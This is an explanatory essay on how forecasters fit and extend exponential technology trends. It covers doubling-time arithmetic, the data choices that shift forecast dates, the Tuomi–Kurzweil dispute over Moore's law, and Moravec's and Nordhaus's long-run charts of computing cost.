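# How technology forecasters extrapolate trends, and how critics test their choice of data

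## How a trend is fitted and extended, and where choices enter

Trend extrapolation is a method of forecasting a technology from its past. A forecaster collects measurements over several years, finds a line or curve that runs close to them, and extends it beyond the last measurement. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that applied the method to technologies as different as fighter jets, skyscrapers and fuel cells. Forecasts that reach the public usually give a date. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, reduces the procedure to picking an indicator, estimating how fast it is changing, and working out when it will cross some threshold.

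Several well-known forecasts of computing and AI use this procedure. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip and extended the line by ten years. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in how much computing a dollar buys until it matched his estimate of how much a human brain does. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that information technologies in general improve exponentially, and has predicted dates for many of the consequences. Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, used hardware trends to estimate when computers could run a whole brain emulation, a computer model that uses recordings and scans of a particular brain to reproduce how it works.

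The research group Epoch AI tracks computing power and AI benchmark scores, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The nonprofit METR charts each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes with a given probability. It publishes the chart on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and updates it as new systems appear. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses time horizons.

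Critics of these forecasts ask whether forecasters picked the series, data points, years or curve because it gave the answer they wanted. They rarely dispute the arithmetic.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time stays constant. With a doubling time of two years, a quantity is 32 times as large after ten years and about 1,000 times as large after twenty. On an ordinary chart, the early values look like a flat line near the bottom.

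A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis by ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks, curves upward. A kink marks a trend break, a date at which the growth rate changes. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber reproduce such a chart in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. It shows processor clock speed departing from its straight line in 2004 while the number of transistors per chip continues along its own line. Logarithmic charts also make errors look small. When the axis spans a factor of a million, a point just below the line may be off by a factor of two.

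To fit the straight line, the forecaster uses the equation

log y = a + bt

where y is the quantity, t is time in years and log is the natural logarithm. The number a sets the height of the line and b its slope. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line as small as possible. Since y doubles whenever bt grows by ln 2, or about 0.693,

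doubling time = ln 2 / b.

The forecast date is the time t* at which the same line reaches the threshold y*, so t* = (log y* − a) / b.

When a price falls, b is negative, and the doubling time means the time the price takes to halve. If a price falls 32% a year, each year's price is 0.68 of the previous year's, so b = ln 0.68 = −0.386, and the price halves in ln 2 / −ln 0.68 = 1.80 years, about 21.6 months. (This is longer than the 1.56 years found by dividing 50% by 32%, because each year's cut applies to an already smaller price.) Slopes differ widely between technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated b at −0.50 for transistors, −0.10 for solar modules and −0.02 for milk in the United States, which means halving times of about 1.4, 7 and 35 years.

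### Six choices

An invented example can show all the choices that go into such a forecast. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster wants to know when laser scanners will measure a million points per second, which the forecaster believes is enough to map a moving crowd. The forecaster lists the speed of the fastest scanner announced in every second year from 2010 to 2020: 1,000 points per second, then 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000. On a logarithmic chart, the six points lie exactly on a straight line with a doubling time of two years. If, for simplicity, the threshold is set at 1,024,000, ten doublings above the 2010 scanner, the line crosses it in 2030.

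The table changes one choice at a time and works out the date again.

| Choice | What changes | Doubling time | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The forecaster's own version | 2.0 years | 2030 |
| Quantity measured | Speed per dollar replaces speed | 3.3 years | 2043 |
| Items counted | One overlooked scanner from 2010 enters | 3.5 years | 2038 |
| Date of each item | Delivery replaces announcement | 2.3 years | 2032 |
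| Window | The series starts in 2000 | 3.3 years | 2039 |
| Shape of the curve | An S-curve with a ceiling of 500,000 | 2.0 years at first, then longer | Never |
| Shape of the curve | Each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before | 2.2 years at first, then shorter | 2027 |
| Threshold | 16 times higher | 2.0 years | 2038 |

Scanner prices in the example rose at a steady rate from $1,000 in 2010 to $4,000 in 2020. Price-performance, the amount of a capability that one unit of money buys, therefore rose from 1 to 8 points per second per dollar. It doubled three times, while speed doubled five times. A forecast of what one well-funded laboratory can do needs speed, and a forecast of mass use needs price. A measure can also change while its name stays the same. Farmer and Lafond's data include prices of television sets, which improved greatly in quality over the years, so a set bought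 in one decade is not equivalent to a set bought in another. METR has replaced its original set of test tasks with a larger one. When Costa compared seven AI systems measured on both, one doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new. An analyst who joins the two series without correcting for this difference changes the slope at the join.

Every series also has a rule, stated or not, for which items it includes. The scanner list is a record series, meaning it includes only machines that beat every earlier one. Suppose a critic finds a specialist's scanner from 2010 that measured 4,000 points per second. It would replace the first entry and remove the 2012 and 2014 scanners, since neither beat it. That one machine would lengthen the doubling time by three quarters. When the rule is stated, readers can see what conclusions the series can support. Farmer and Lafond began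 with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs fell by a statistically significant amount, because they wanted to study technologies that improve. Crude oil and nuclear electricity were among the 13 they dropped. Their sample is suited to studying how technologies that improve steadily do so, but it can't be used to estimate how often a new technology will improve at all.

Forecasters also have to choose which date to use for each item. A machine has a date of announcement, of first delivery and perhaps of first working prototype. In the table, the 2020 scanner reached customers only in 2022, while the others shipped in the year they were announced. If all six had shipped two years late, using delivery dates would have moved the crossing to 2032 without changing the doubling time. Delays distort the slope only when they differ between early and late items.

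The window matters most when the series contains a trend break. In the example, a scanner of 2000 measured 500 points per second, so speed had doubled only once in the ten years before the forecaster's series begins. Starting in 2010 treats that earlier pace as irrelevant, while starting in 2000 averages it with the later one. The same choice arises with METR's series. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, or doubling times of roughly 7.6 and 3.6 months. The end points of a window can also affect the result a great deal. In the forecasting method that Farmer and Lafond test, the estimated slope is the difference between the last and first values divided by the number of years, so the values in between do not affect it.

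An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, passes a steepest point and levels off at a ceiling. The one in the table runs within 6% of all six scanner speeds and never comes near the threshold. The accelerating curve stays within about 10% of the same speeds but crosses the threshold in 2027. The same problem arose in real data when Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading AI systems, a series to which METR had fitted an exponential. Their curve had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. Its mean squared error was also far smaller, 27 against 340, but they call the comparison unfair because they had minimised errors in the time horizon itself, where the largest recent values dominate, while METR had minimised errors in its logarithm. METR objects that small differences in early data give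 S-curves wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR still found some capabilities on an exponential path.

The threshold often comes from a separate estimate, such as how much computing a brain does, and that estimate may be uncertain by a large factor. Raising the threshold by a factor of F delays the crossing by log₂ F doubling times, so a factor of 16 delays it by four doubling times, or eight years for the scanners. An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor has the same effect, because it changes a but not b. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of METR's human completion times and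 found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by about five months. For solar modules, at seven years, the same factor would move a forecast by more than eight years.

### Fit, forecast and honest selection

A close fit shows that a curve passes near the points the forecaster chose. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. Ge and colleagues give METR's R² as 0.98. The scanner series dated by delivery also has an R² of 0.98, but it crosses the threshold almost three years later than the original. Any series that climbs fairly steadily through many doublings will have a high R², because most of its variation comes from the climb.

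The future can also depart from a curve that described the past correctly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives a small example from the training of a language model. An S-curve fitted the model's accuracy well over the first 80,000 training steps, then overshot the true accuracy by about 11 percentage points at 1.4 million steps. Knowing the right kind of curve would not remove the error either. Farmer and Lafond treat technological progress as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm of cost moves by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

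τ + τ²/m.

The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, which adds up with each year of the forecast. When the slope is estimated from ten yearly changes, the expected squared error at ten years is about 18 times what it is at one year. An ordinary regression understates this growth because it assumes that each miss is a temporary deviation from a fixed line.

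There is also no general rule for choosing a curve. In the studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed, the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-curve, forecast fuel-cell technology better than the ordinary S-curve did, but it forecast the efficiency of organic light-emitting diodes less well than a different method.

With two defensible options for each of the six choices, one set of scanners yields 64 possible forecasts. A striking date doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster tried many of them and published one. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*, which is about significance tests, mostly in psychology. Researchers accused of hunting for a result often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken answer that the researchers would have run a different, equally reasonable analysis had the data come out differently, so the data helped determine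 which analysis they ran even though they didn't search for a result.

The same thing can happen with a trend. Our forecaster has a respectable reason for leaving out the scanner of 2000, which used an older kind of laser. But if that scanner had fallen on the line, the forecaster might well have kept it as proof of how far back the trend goes. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is slight where real differences are large and measurements are precise. By that reasoning, it is safe to claim that scanners improved greatly, since every choice above leaves at least an eightfold gain, but it is not safe to rely on the predicted year of 2030.

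Selection can also come from what is practical to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI benchmarks lean towards clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark each attempt as a success or failure. He says he does not blame the benchmarks' makers for this. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI systems do much worse when people judge the whole result.

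Since good faith settles so little, critics go to the data, and they have five main tests:

- They add the data that the forecaster left out and fit the curve again.
- They move the start or end of the window to see whether the doubling time holds.
- They fit other curve shapes to the same points and compare them, allowing for the fact that a curve with more adjustable numbers will fit better anyway.
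- They run a hindcast, which fits the model to early data only and compares its forecast with the later data.
- They score forecasts that have come due against what happened.

Hindcasts are a demanding standard in practice. Tsai and colleagues read 327 articles in full and kept the 25 that met three conditions, one of which was that the article test its forecasts on data held back from the fit. Even a hindcast can make a method look better than it is, because its designer usually knows how the later data turned out. Scoring a published forecast avoids that problem but requires waiting until the forecast date.

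## Moore's law and the question of which chips to count

Moore's law is the claim, in several versions, that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Ilkka Tuomi, then a researcher at the European Commission, argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that it had never been true. He plotted the processors that Intel had listed and found no constant doubling time. Kurzweil replied that most of those processors did not belong in the series. To judge between them, one must know which chips Moore counted, and he counted different ones in 1965 and 1975.

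### The forecast of 1965

Moore (1965), then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, considered manufacturing costs in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Packaging made up most of the cost of a simple chip, so each extra component (a transistor, resistor or the like) lowered the cost per component. Beyond a certain number, however, more of the finished chips had faults, and the cost per component rose again. Moore put the number with the lowest cost per component at 50 in 1965 and expected it to be about 1,000 in 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much.

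Moore wrote that the number of components per chip at which each component cost least had roughly doubled every year, and that he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, the number would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also checked that such a chip could be built. Existing methods could already fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch.

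According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. One component in 1959, doubled every year for sixteen years, gives 65,536 in 1975. But Moore's cost curves imply slower growth. Tuomi reads them as showing that in 1962 the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip. Growth from 10 to 50 by 1965 means a doubling every 15.5 months, and at that rate the chip with the cheapest components in 1975 would have had about 11,000. Moore got the yearly doubling from chips that companies had built, and Tuomi points out that he presented these as the cheapest of their time. Using them instead of the cost curves raised the 1975 forecast sixfold.

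### How Moore checked his own forecast

Moore, by then at Intel, reviewed the forecast at an engineering conference in 1975. His latest data point was a charge-coupled device, a memory chip that stores each bit as a small packet of electric charge. The chip was about to go on sale and held 16,384 bits. According to Tuomi, Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components on his chart but assumed 64,000 in his calculations.

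The result depends on how many components one counts for each bit. Four per bit gives 65,536, which matches the forecast exactly. Two per bit gives 32,768, one doubling short, and one per bit falls two doublings short. Tuomi cites a historian who accepted the highest count, but concludes that no 64,000-component chip existed in 1975. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* credits Moore with nine doublings in the ten years, which fits the middle count. Semiconductor Digest adds that Moore's original count included resistors and capacitors, so a later count of transistors alone makes the forecast look worse. These differences don't change the growth rate much, since nine doublings in ten years is one every 13.3 months and eight is one every 15.

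Tuomi's other objection is more serious. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, and the charge-coupled memory was probably not that chip. Intel sold it under two product names for a few months and then stopped making it. It was also not typical, since Intel's 8080 processor, from about the same time, had 4,500 transistors. In Moore's defence, Intel also introduced a more conventional memory chip in 1975, the 2116, with a little over 16,384 transistors and about 16,384 capacitors. It too would have put him within one doubling of his forecast for the most complex chip, though it doesn't show which chip had the lowest cost per component.

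Moore then divided the growth since 1959 into three parts. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these give a factor of 640, so he needed another factor of 100 to reach 64,000. He attributed it to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better ways of isolating and arranging components. With 32,000 components, the remaining factor would have been only 50.

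Moore thought engineers had nearly exhausted the gains from clever design, so future growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines. Together, these had produced a 640-fold gain in 16 years, or a doubling every 20.6 months. He therefore lowered his forecast, predicting that from about 1980 the component count of the most complex chips would double roughly every two years. The disputed count of 64,000 components affects how much past growth is attributed to clever design, but not this forecast.

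When Moore changed the rate, he also changed which chips he counted, following the most complex chip instead of the cheapest per component. Tuomi reports that in 1979 Moore called the line a limit and plotted Intel's chips of 1977 and 1978 beneath it. Most had between ten and a thousand times fewer components than the limit allowed. Moore explained that engineers struggled to design products that could use so many components. Pocket calculators and memory chips, which were simple to design and sold in large numbers, had let the industry avoid the problem. Because the 1979 line was a limit, a chip far below it was not evidence against Moore's claim that year, though it might have been evidence against his claim of 1965.

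### The 18 months

Other versions soon joined Moore's two.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chip | About 24 months |
| Popular from the 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months |
| Popular from the early 1990s | Power of a processor | 18 months |
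| Popular later in the 1990s | Computing power at a fixed price | 18 months |

Tuomi quotes Moore as saying in 2000, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years". Moore said the 18-month figure came from a colleague at Intel, who had combined the two-year doubling with the rise in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Tuomi doubts this because people were already using the figure in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. Moore did mention 18 months in a 1997 speech, but he meant processor performance, which he expected to double every 18 to 24 months.

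The misattribution still spread widely. In *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil wrote that Moore announced a doubling time of 24 months in the 1960s and shortened it to 18 ten years later. Both figures are wrong, and Moore actually lengthened the period. In April 2002, Intel's website credited Moore with the 18-month figure. The semiconductor industry's joint roadmap of 2001 also defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but based its near-term processor forecasts on a doubling time of three years.

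For memory chips, however, 18 months was about right. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote a textbook by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson, which says that makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled chip capacity every three years for two decades, equivalent to doubling it every 18 months. The pace then slowed to a doubling every two years from 1998, and to a single doubling between 2006 and 2010. A letter in Physics Today's *More on Moore's Law* also says that memory chips grew faster than processors. According to the letter, the 18-month pace dates to the mid-1970s and no longer held by the end of the 1980s.

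### Tuomi's count of Intel processors

Tuomi remarks that few people who quoted the law seemed to have checked it. He begins with the figures on Intel's own page about Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months from the first figure gives about 1.49 billion transistors in 2000, about 35 times the actual number. Doubling every two years gives 52 million, or 10 million too many. Tuomi counts this as an error too, though a smaller one, but a two-year doubling would have reached 42 million only seven or eight months early.

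A single exponential curve fit Intel's figures less closely in the middle. The Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors, about 5 million below the curve. That gap is roughly three quarters of a doubling, or a delay of about a year and a half.

For the main test Tuomi turned to an Intel reference guide that gave the specifications of all its processors. Most charts of Moore's law show a few famous chips. Tuomi plotted every Intel microprocessor up to the Pentium III and Celeron, including the variants within each family, and fitted three exponential trends:

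| Part of the series | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| First decade of microprocessors | About 22 months, very irregular |
| After the introduction of the 80386 family | About 33 months |
| Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families | About 54 months |

On these figures, growth slowed at each stage, so no single doubling time describes the whole period. Tuomi found something similar for speed. The number of instructions that Intel's processors executed per second rose about tenfold in the first ten years, a doubling time of a little over three years, and then did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982. He concluded that the end of Moore's law was not in sight for only one reason, which was that the law had never been valid.

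### Dating a chip and counting its memory

Tuomi also questions the measurements behind any such chart. A chip stays in production for about a decade, and most charts of Moore's law do not specify which of those years they use. The 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when customers could first buy it, or to about 1983, when shipments peaked and the cost of production was presumably lowest. With a doubling time of two years, that seven-year difference corresponds to growth by a factor of about eleven.

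The industry roadmap distinguishes four stages in a chip's life: demonstration, introduction, volume production and lowest cost. Tuomi gives the dates for the 1-gigabit memory chip, which has 65,536 times the capacity of the 16-kilobit chip, or 16 doublings. Its makers demonstrated it in 1997, introduced it in 1999 and expected volume production in 2003. Between the introduction of the older chip in 1976 and the newer one in 1999, capacity doubled every 17 months. But a chart that placed the older chip at its peak in 1983 and the newer one at its demonstration in 1997 would show a doubling every 10.5 months. One that ran from the older chip's introduction to the newer one's expected volume production would show a doubling every 20 months. A forecaster who doesn't state which stage dates each chip could get any of these results.

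The choice also affects how accurate Moore's first forecast looks. He was predicting when a chip would be cheapest per component, so the later date suits it better. If each bit counts as a transistor and a capacitor, the 16-kilobit chip had about 33,000 components in 1983, compared with 50 for the cheapest chip of 1965. That is a doubling every 23 months instead of every 12. The estimate is rough because shipments are only a stand-in for cost, but it suggests that the yearly doubling held for the most advanced chips and not for the ones Moore's forecast was about.

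The second problem is cache, a small, fast memory that holds the data a processor needs next. Beginning with the 486 series, Intel put cache on the processor chip, and memory packs transistors much more densely than the rest of a processor does. The Celeron Intel introduced in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. A second version released a couple of months later at the same clock speed had 19 million, because Intel had moved more memory onto the chip. Tuomi writes that by 2001 most of the Pentium 4's transistors were cache. He attributes the rapid rise in transistor counts in the last few years of the data to processors catching up with memory chips.

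Under either of Moore's definitions, cache transistors are components, so counting them is not an error. Their inclusion matters when someone uses the transistor count to measure how much a processor can do.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil was defending a wider claim, his law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies keep improving exponentially as one technology replaces another, and that the exponential rate itself rises. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that he would debate the law with Tuomi at a conference that year. In a written reply, also from 2003, Kurzweil made three objections to Tuomi's treatment of chips.

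The first argument was that only the best-value processor of each date belongs in the series, because progress means what a buyer can get at the time, not the weaker products still on sale. Including every processor also creates a statistical problem. Intel released the Pentium II in 18 variations, including versions for portable computers. A chart of every processor gives such a family many points at similar heights, spread over several years, and these points flatten the fitted line. The slope then depends partly on how many versions Intel chose to sell.

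Kurzweil, however, selects the processor with the most performance for the money. His rule differs from both of Moore's, because that processor need not have the most components or the cheapest ones. It suits the claim he cares about, which concerns price-performance. For Moore's 1975 version, the natural series would be the most complex chip at each date. Kurzweil's rule and this one both leave out most of the processors that Tuomi included, so Tuomi's chart is a poor test of either claim. It is a fairer test of the popular statement that the number of transistors on "a chip" doubles every 18 months, because that statement doesn't specify which chip.

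Kurzweil's second objection was that Tuomi's three lines leave out the upward jumps in transistor count between the end of one line and the start of the next. If a company quadruples its transistor count every four years and sells variants of the same design in between, a line fitted to the variants of any one design is flat, even though the count doubles every two years on average.

Intel's transistor counts support this. They rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, a factor of about 18,700. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months. Without jumps between chip families, growth at Tuomi's rates would have meant a doubling every 22 months from 1971 until Intel introduced the 80386 in 1985, every 33 months until the Pentium in 1993, and every 54 months until 2000. That gives only 12.1 doublings, and the Pentium 4 would have had about 10 million transistors. The remaining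 factor of four comes from the jumps between families and from the Pentium 4 itself, which was released too late for Tuomi's chart.

That factor includes the late surge in cache, which makes Moore's forecast look slightly more accurate, as Tuomi could point out. If the series stops at the Pentium II in 1997, before most of the surge, the transistor count still doubles every 26.7 months. Processors therefore kept roughly to the two years that Moore forecast in 1975, though with long pauses and sudden steps. Tuomi's figure of 54 months describes growth within a few product families.

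Changing a single date can cause the same kind of shift. Tuomi illustrates his second period with the rise from 275,000 transistors on 80386 chips in 1988 to 1.4 million on a version of the 80486 at the end of 1992. With those dates, the count doubled every 20 to 25 months. If the starting date is instead 1985, when the 80386 first appeared, the count doubled about every three years.

Kurzweil's third objection was that Tuomi had miscalculated doubling times, and for prices he was right. Tuomi had collected estimates of how fast the quality-adjusted price of computing fell each year and converted them into halving times. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in about 16 months. Tuomi's figure was 24 months, which is how long a price rising by 41% a year takes to double (ln 2 / ln 1.41). All six of his conversions are consistent with this mistake.

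| Prices adjusted for quality | Fall per year | Halving time in Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, slower estimates before 1990 | 20% | 45 months | 37 months |
| Computers, faster estimates before 1990 | 30% | 32 months | 23 months |
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
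| Personal computers, 1995–2000, another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The correction matters most for the late 1990s, when desktop prices in one data set halved in less than the popular figure of 18 months. Tuomi also reports falls in chip prices without converting them to halving times. Microprocessor prices fell 35% a year from 1985 to 1996, which means they halved every 19 months. Memory prices halved about every 16 months in the late 1970s and every 18 months in the early 1980s, after which halving took more than three years. So 18 months was a fair description of prices for some products and periods, contrary to the impression Tuomi gives.

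His broader point still holds after the correction, because the halving time for desktop computers fell from 42 months to 16 within a generation. The last two rows of the table cover nearly the same years but differ by a factor of almost three, because economists disagree about how to value a faster processor or a larger disk. That uncertainty in the measure makes it hard to confirm or refute a claim that prices halve every 18 months.

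### Two meanings of "exponential"

Part of Kurzweil's reply attacked a claim Tuomi had not made. Kurzweil recalled using a computer at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars and ran at 0.25 MIPS (250,000 instructions per second). He had recently bought one that ran at 1,000 MIPS for $2,000. He wrote that neither machine could have existed if Tuomi were right, and accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear. Muehlhauser and Rieber, who quote the passage, object that Tuomi's views don't imply this and that he never called the trends linear. They think Tuomi used "exponential" in its strict sense while Kurzweil used it very loosely. They say this becomes clearer in Tuomi's rejoinder to Kurzweil.

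Growth is strictly exponential only if the doubling time stays constant, though the word is also used loosely for any quantity that has multiplied many times over. Kurzweil's two computers are evidence for the loose claim. If "several million" means three million, price-performance rose about six-million-fold in 36 years, an average doubling time of 19 months. But two data points can't show whether that growth was steady, slowing down, or a burst followed by a long pause.

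Tuomi's strict test can also mislead, because no real series has a perfectly constant doubling time, and a critic who treats every irregularity as a refutation will reject them all. A forecaster needs to know how much the rate varies and whether it keeps changing in the same direction. Tuomi's segments suggested a steady slowdown, with the doubling time rising from 22 months to 54, and he warned that Moore's law was increasingly misleading as a guide to the future. A doubling time of 54 months, extended ten years from the Pentium 4, gives a processor with about 200 million transistors in 2010, while a doubling time of two years gives 1.3 billion. Intel's six-core desktop processor of that year, the Core i7-980X, had 1.17 billion.

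### Transistor counts since then

The later record is less tidy, partly because the data have gaps. Tuomi complained that Intel had left transistor counts out of its processor summaries since late 1999. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) describes a similar gap in its own data, which have no counts for the most important processors of 2014 to 2017 because Intel had again stopped releasing them. Large AMD processors released after the gap fit the pre-2014 trend line. This suggests that the industry's best chips kept to the trend, but the line continues only because the series now includes a second company's products.

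Transistor counts have also grown faster than shrinking transistors can explain. The same analysis found that smaller transistors alone could not keep up with Moore's law and that the largest graphics processors were growing in area. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) treats density, the number of transistors in a given area, as the more meaningful measure and puts its doubling time at more than three years. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) follows the number of transistors per chip and finds the law still in force in 2022, though the doubling time tends to lengthen. Both results can hold because the count still doubles every two years if density doubles every three and chip area doubles every six.

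Chips cannot keep growing like this, because the machines that print them can expose only a limited area at a time. Manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell processor for AI, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two dies. From the Pentium 4 to Blackwell, the transistor count doubled every 23.5 months on average if the package counts as one chip, and every 25.5 months if each die counts separately. Both figures are close to Moore's two years, but Blackwell is a far larger and more expensive product than a desktop processor of 2000.

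Its size and price would have mattered to Moore in 1965, when he was asking which chip made each component cheapest. The evidence on that question is much thinner, because chipmakers rarely publish their cost per transistor. Outside estimates have differed since the early 2010s on whether that cost is still falling. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) argues that Moore's law cannot end, because its definition changes as the industry does. This is accurate as a history of the phrase, and it gives forecasters a reason to specify the chip, the date and the unit before drawing a trend line.

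## The century-long chart of computing cost

Moore's law describes chips, and Moore's own series starts in 1959. Moravec and Kurzweil extended the record back to 1900 by measuring how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys, which let them put mechanical calculators and microprocessors on the same chart. On their chart, price-performance rises throughout the century and the rise gets steeper. Kurzweil drew a general law from this pattern. The Yale economist William Nordhaus later collected the prices and speeds of old machines from original documents and found enormous progress after 1945 but hardly any before.

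### One curve from five technologies

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted the MIPS that $1,000 bought for 150 machines dated from 1900 to 1997. He estimated that this figure grew a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, doubling every four years as mechanical and electromechanical calculators steadily improved, and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling every two years. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives doubling times of 18 months for the 1980s and one year for the 1990s.

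Nobody ever measured a hand-cranked calculator in MIPS, so Moravec needed a yardstick that worked for every machine. He defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second and estimated it from four properties. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, prints the formula as

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

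Memory and word length are measured in bits, and times in seconds. Word length is the number of bits the machine handles in one step. The numerator approximates the information in one operation. The denominator is the average time per operation for a program that does seven additions for every multiplication.

For example, Nordhaus's standard clerk, a person with a pencil, adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80, so the denominator is (49 + 80) / 8, or about 16 seconds. A five-digit number holds about 16.6 bits. If the clerk remembers one digit at a time, or 3.3 bits, the numerator is 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16. The clerk's power is therefore about 16 / 16, or 1, the unit Nordhaus uses for every later machine.

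Memory counts for very little in this formula, because it enters only as a logarithm. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of 1900–1939 had 266 bits of memory and the median machine of 2000–2006 had 16 billion. With 32-bit words, that increase raises the top half from 30 to 56, less than a doubling. Practically all the growth in a machine's score comes from faster arithmetic. (An earlier version of the study, Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, prints the word length whole instead of halved, which would make the rise from 46 to 72 and leave the trend almost unchanged.)

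The formula also counts only addition and multiplication, and it ignores all gains from software, programming languages and operating systems. This is reasonable for comparing a calculator with a clerk, since both mostly added up columns of figures, but less suitable for a modern computer, which does many things that no number of clerks could have attempted.

Kurzweil's version of the chart has 49 well-known computers from five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil argued that each technology took over as the previous one reached its limits, so the end of Moore's law need not end the growth of computing. His source list, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's table of machines and 1988 book. The two charts share data, so their agreement doesn't independently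 confirm the trend.

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's explanation of the curve. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) derives it from two assumptions. The speed of computation, V, is proportional to the world's stock of knowledge, W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the speed of computation:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and so

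W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

In Kurzweil's model, knowledge and computing speed both grow exponentially because each increases the other. The exponent contains only constants, so the doubling time never changes. In his data, however, the doubling time of computer power falls from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle and one year by the time he wrote. To model this acceleration, he also has to assume that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise with them.

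The second equation is hard to believe for 1910, when engineers got little of their knowledge from calculating machines. It becomes more plausible once computers help to design computers. The early part of the chart is therefore an important test, since a law that holds across successive technologies should be visible there too.

### Two disputed machines

In *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), Tuomi disputed particular points on Kurzweil's chart, including the price given for the IBM 7090, a transistor computer of 1959. He also noticed that the machine plotted at 1900 was Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which Babbage designed in the 1830s but never built, so it had no selling price or measured speed. Kurzweil replied that removing the disputed points barely changes the trend.

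If "the trend" means one line through the whole century, he was right. Suppose 49 machines are spaced evenly from 1900 to 1998 and the first is wrong by a factor of ten. Correcting it changes the slope of the least-squares line by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Moravec's figures imply a total gain of about a hundred trillion-fold, or roughly 33% a year, so the change is under 1% of the slope. An error in the IBM 7090 affects the slope even less, because the machine sits near the middle of the chart, where an error mostly moves the whole line up or down.

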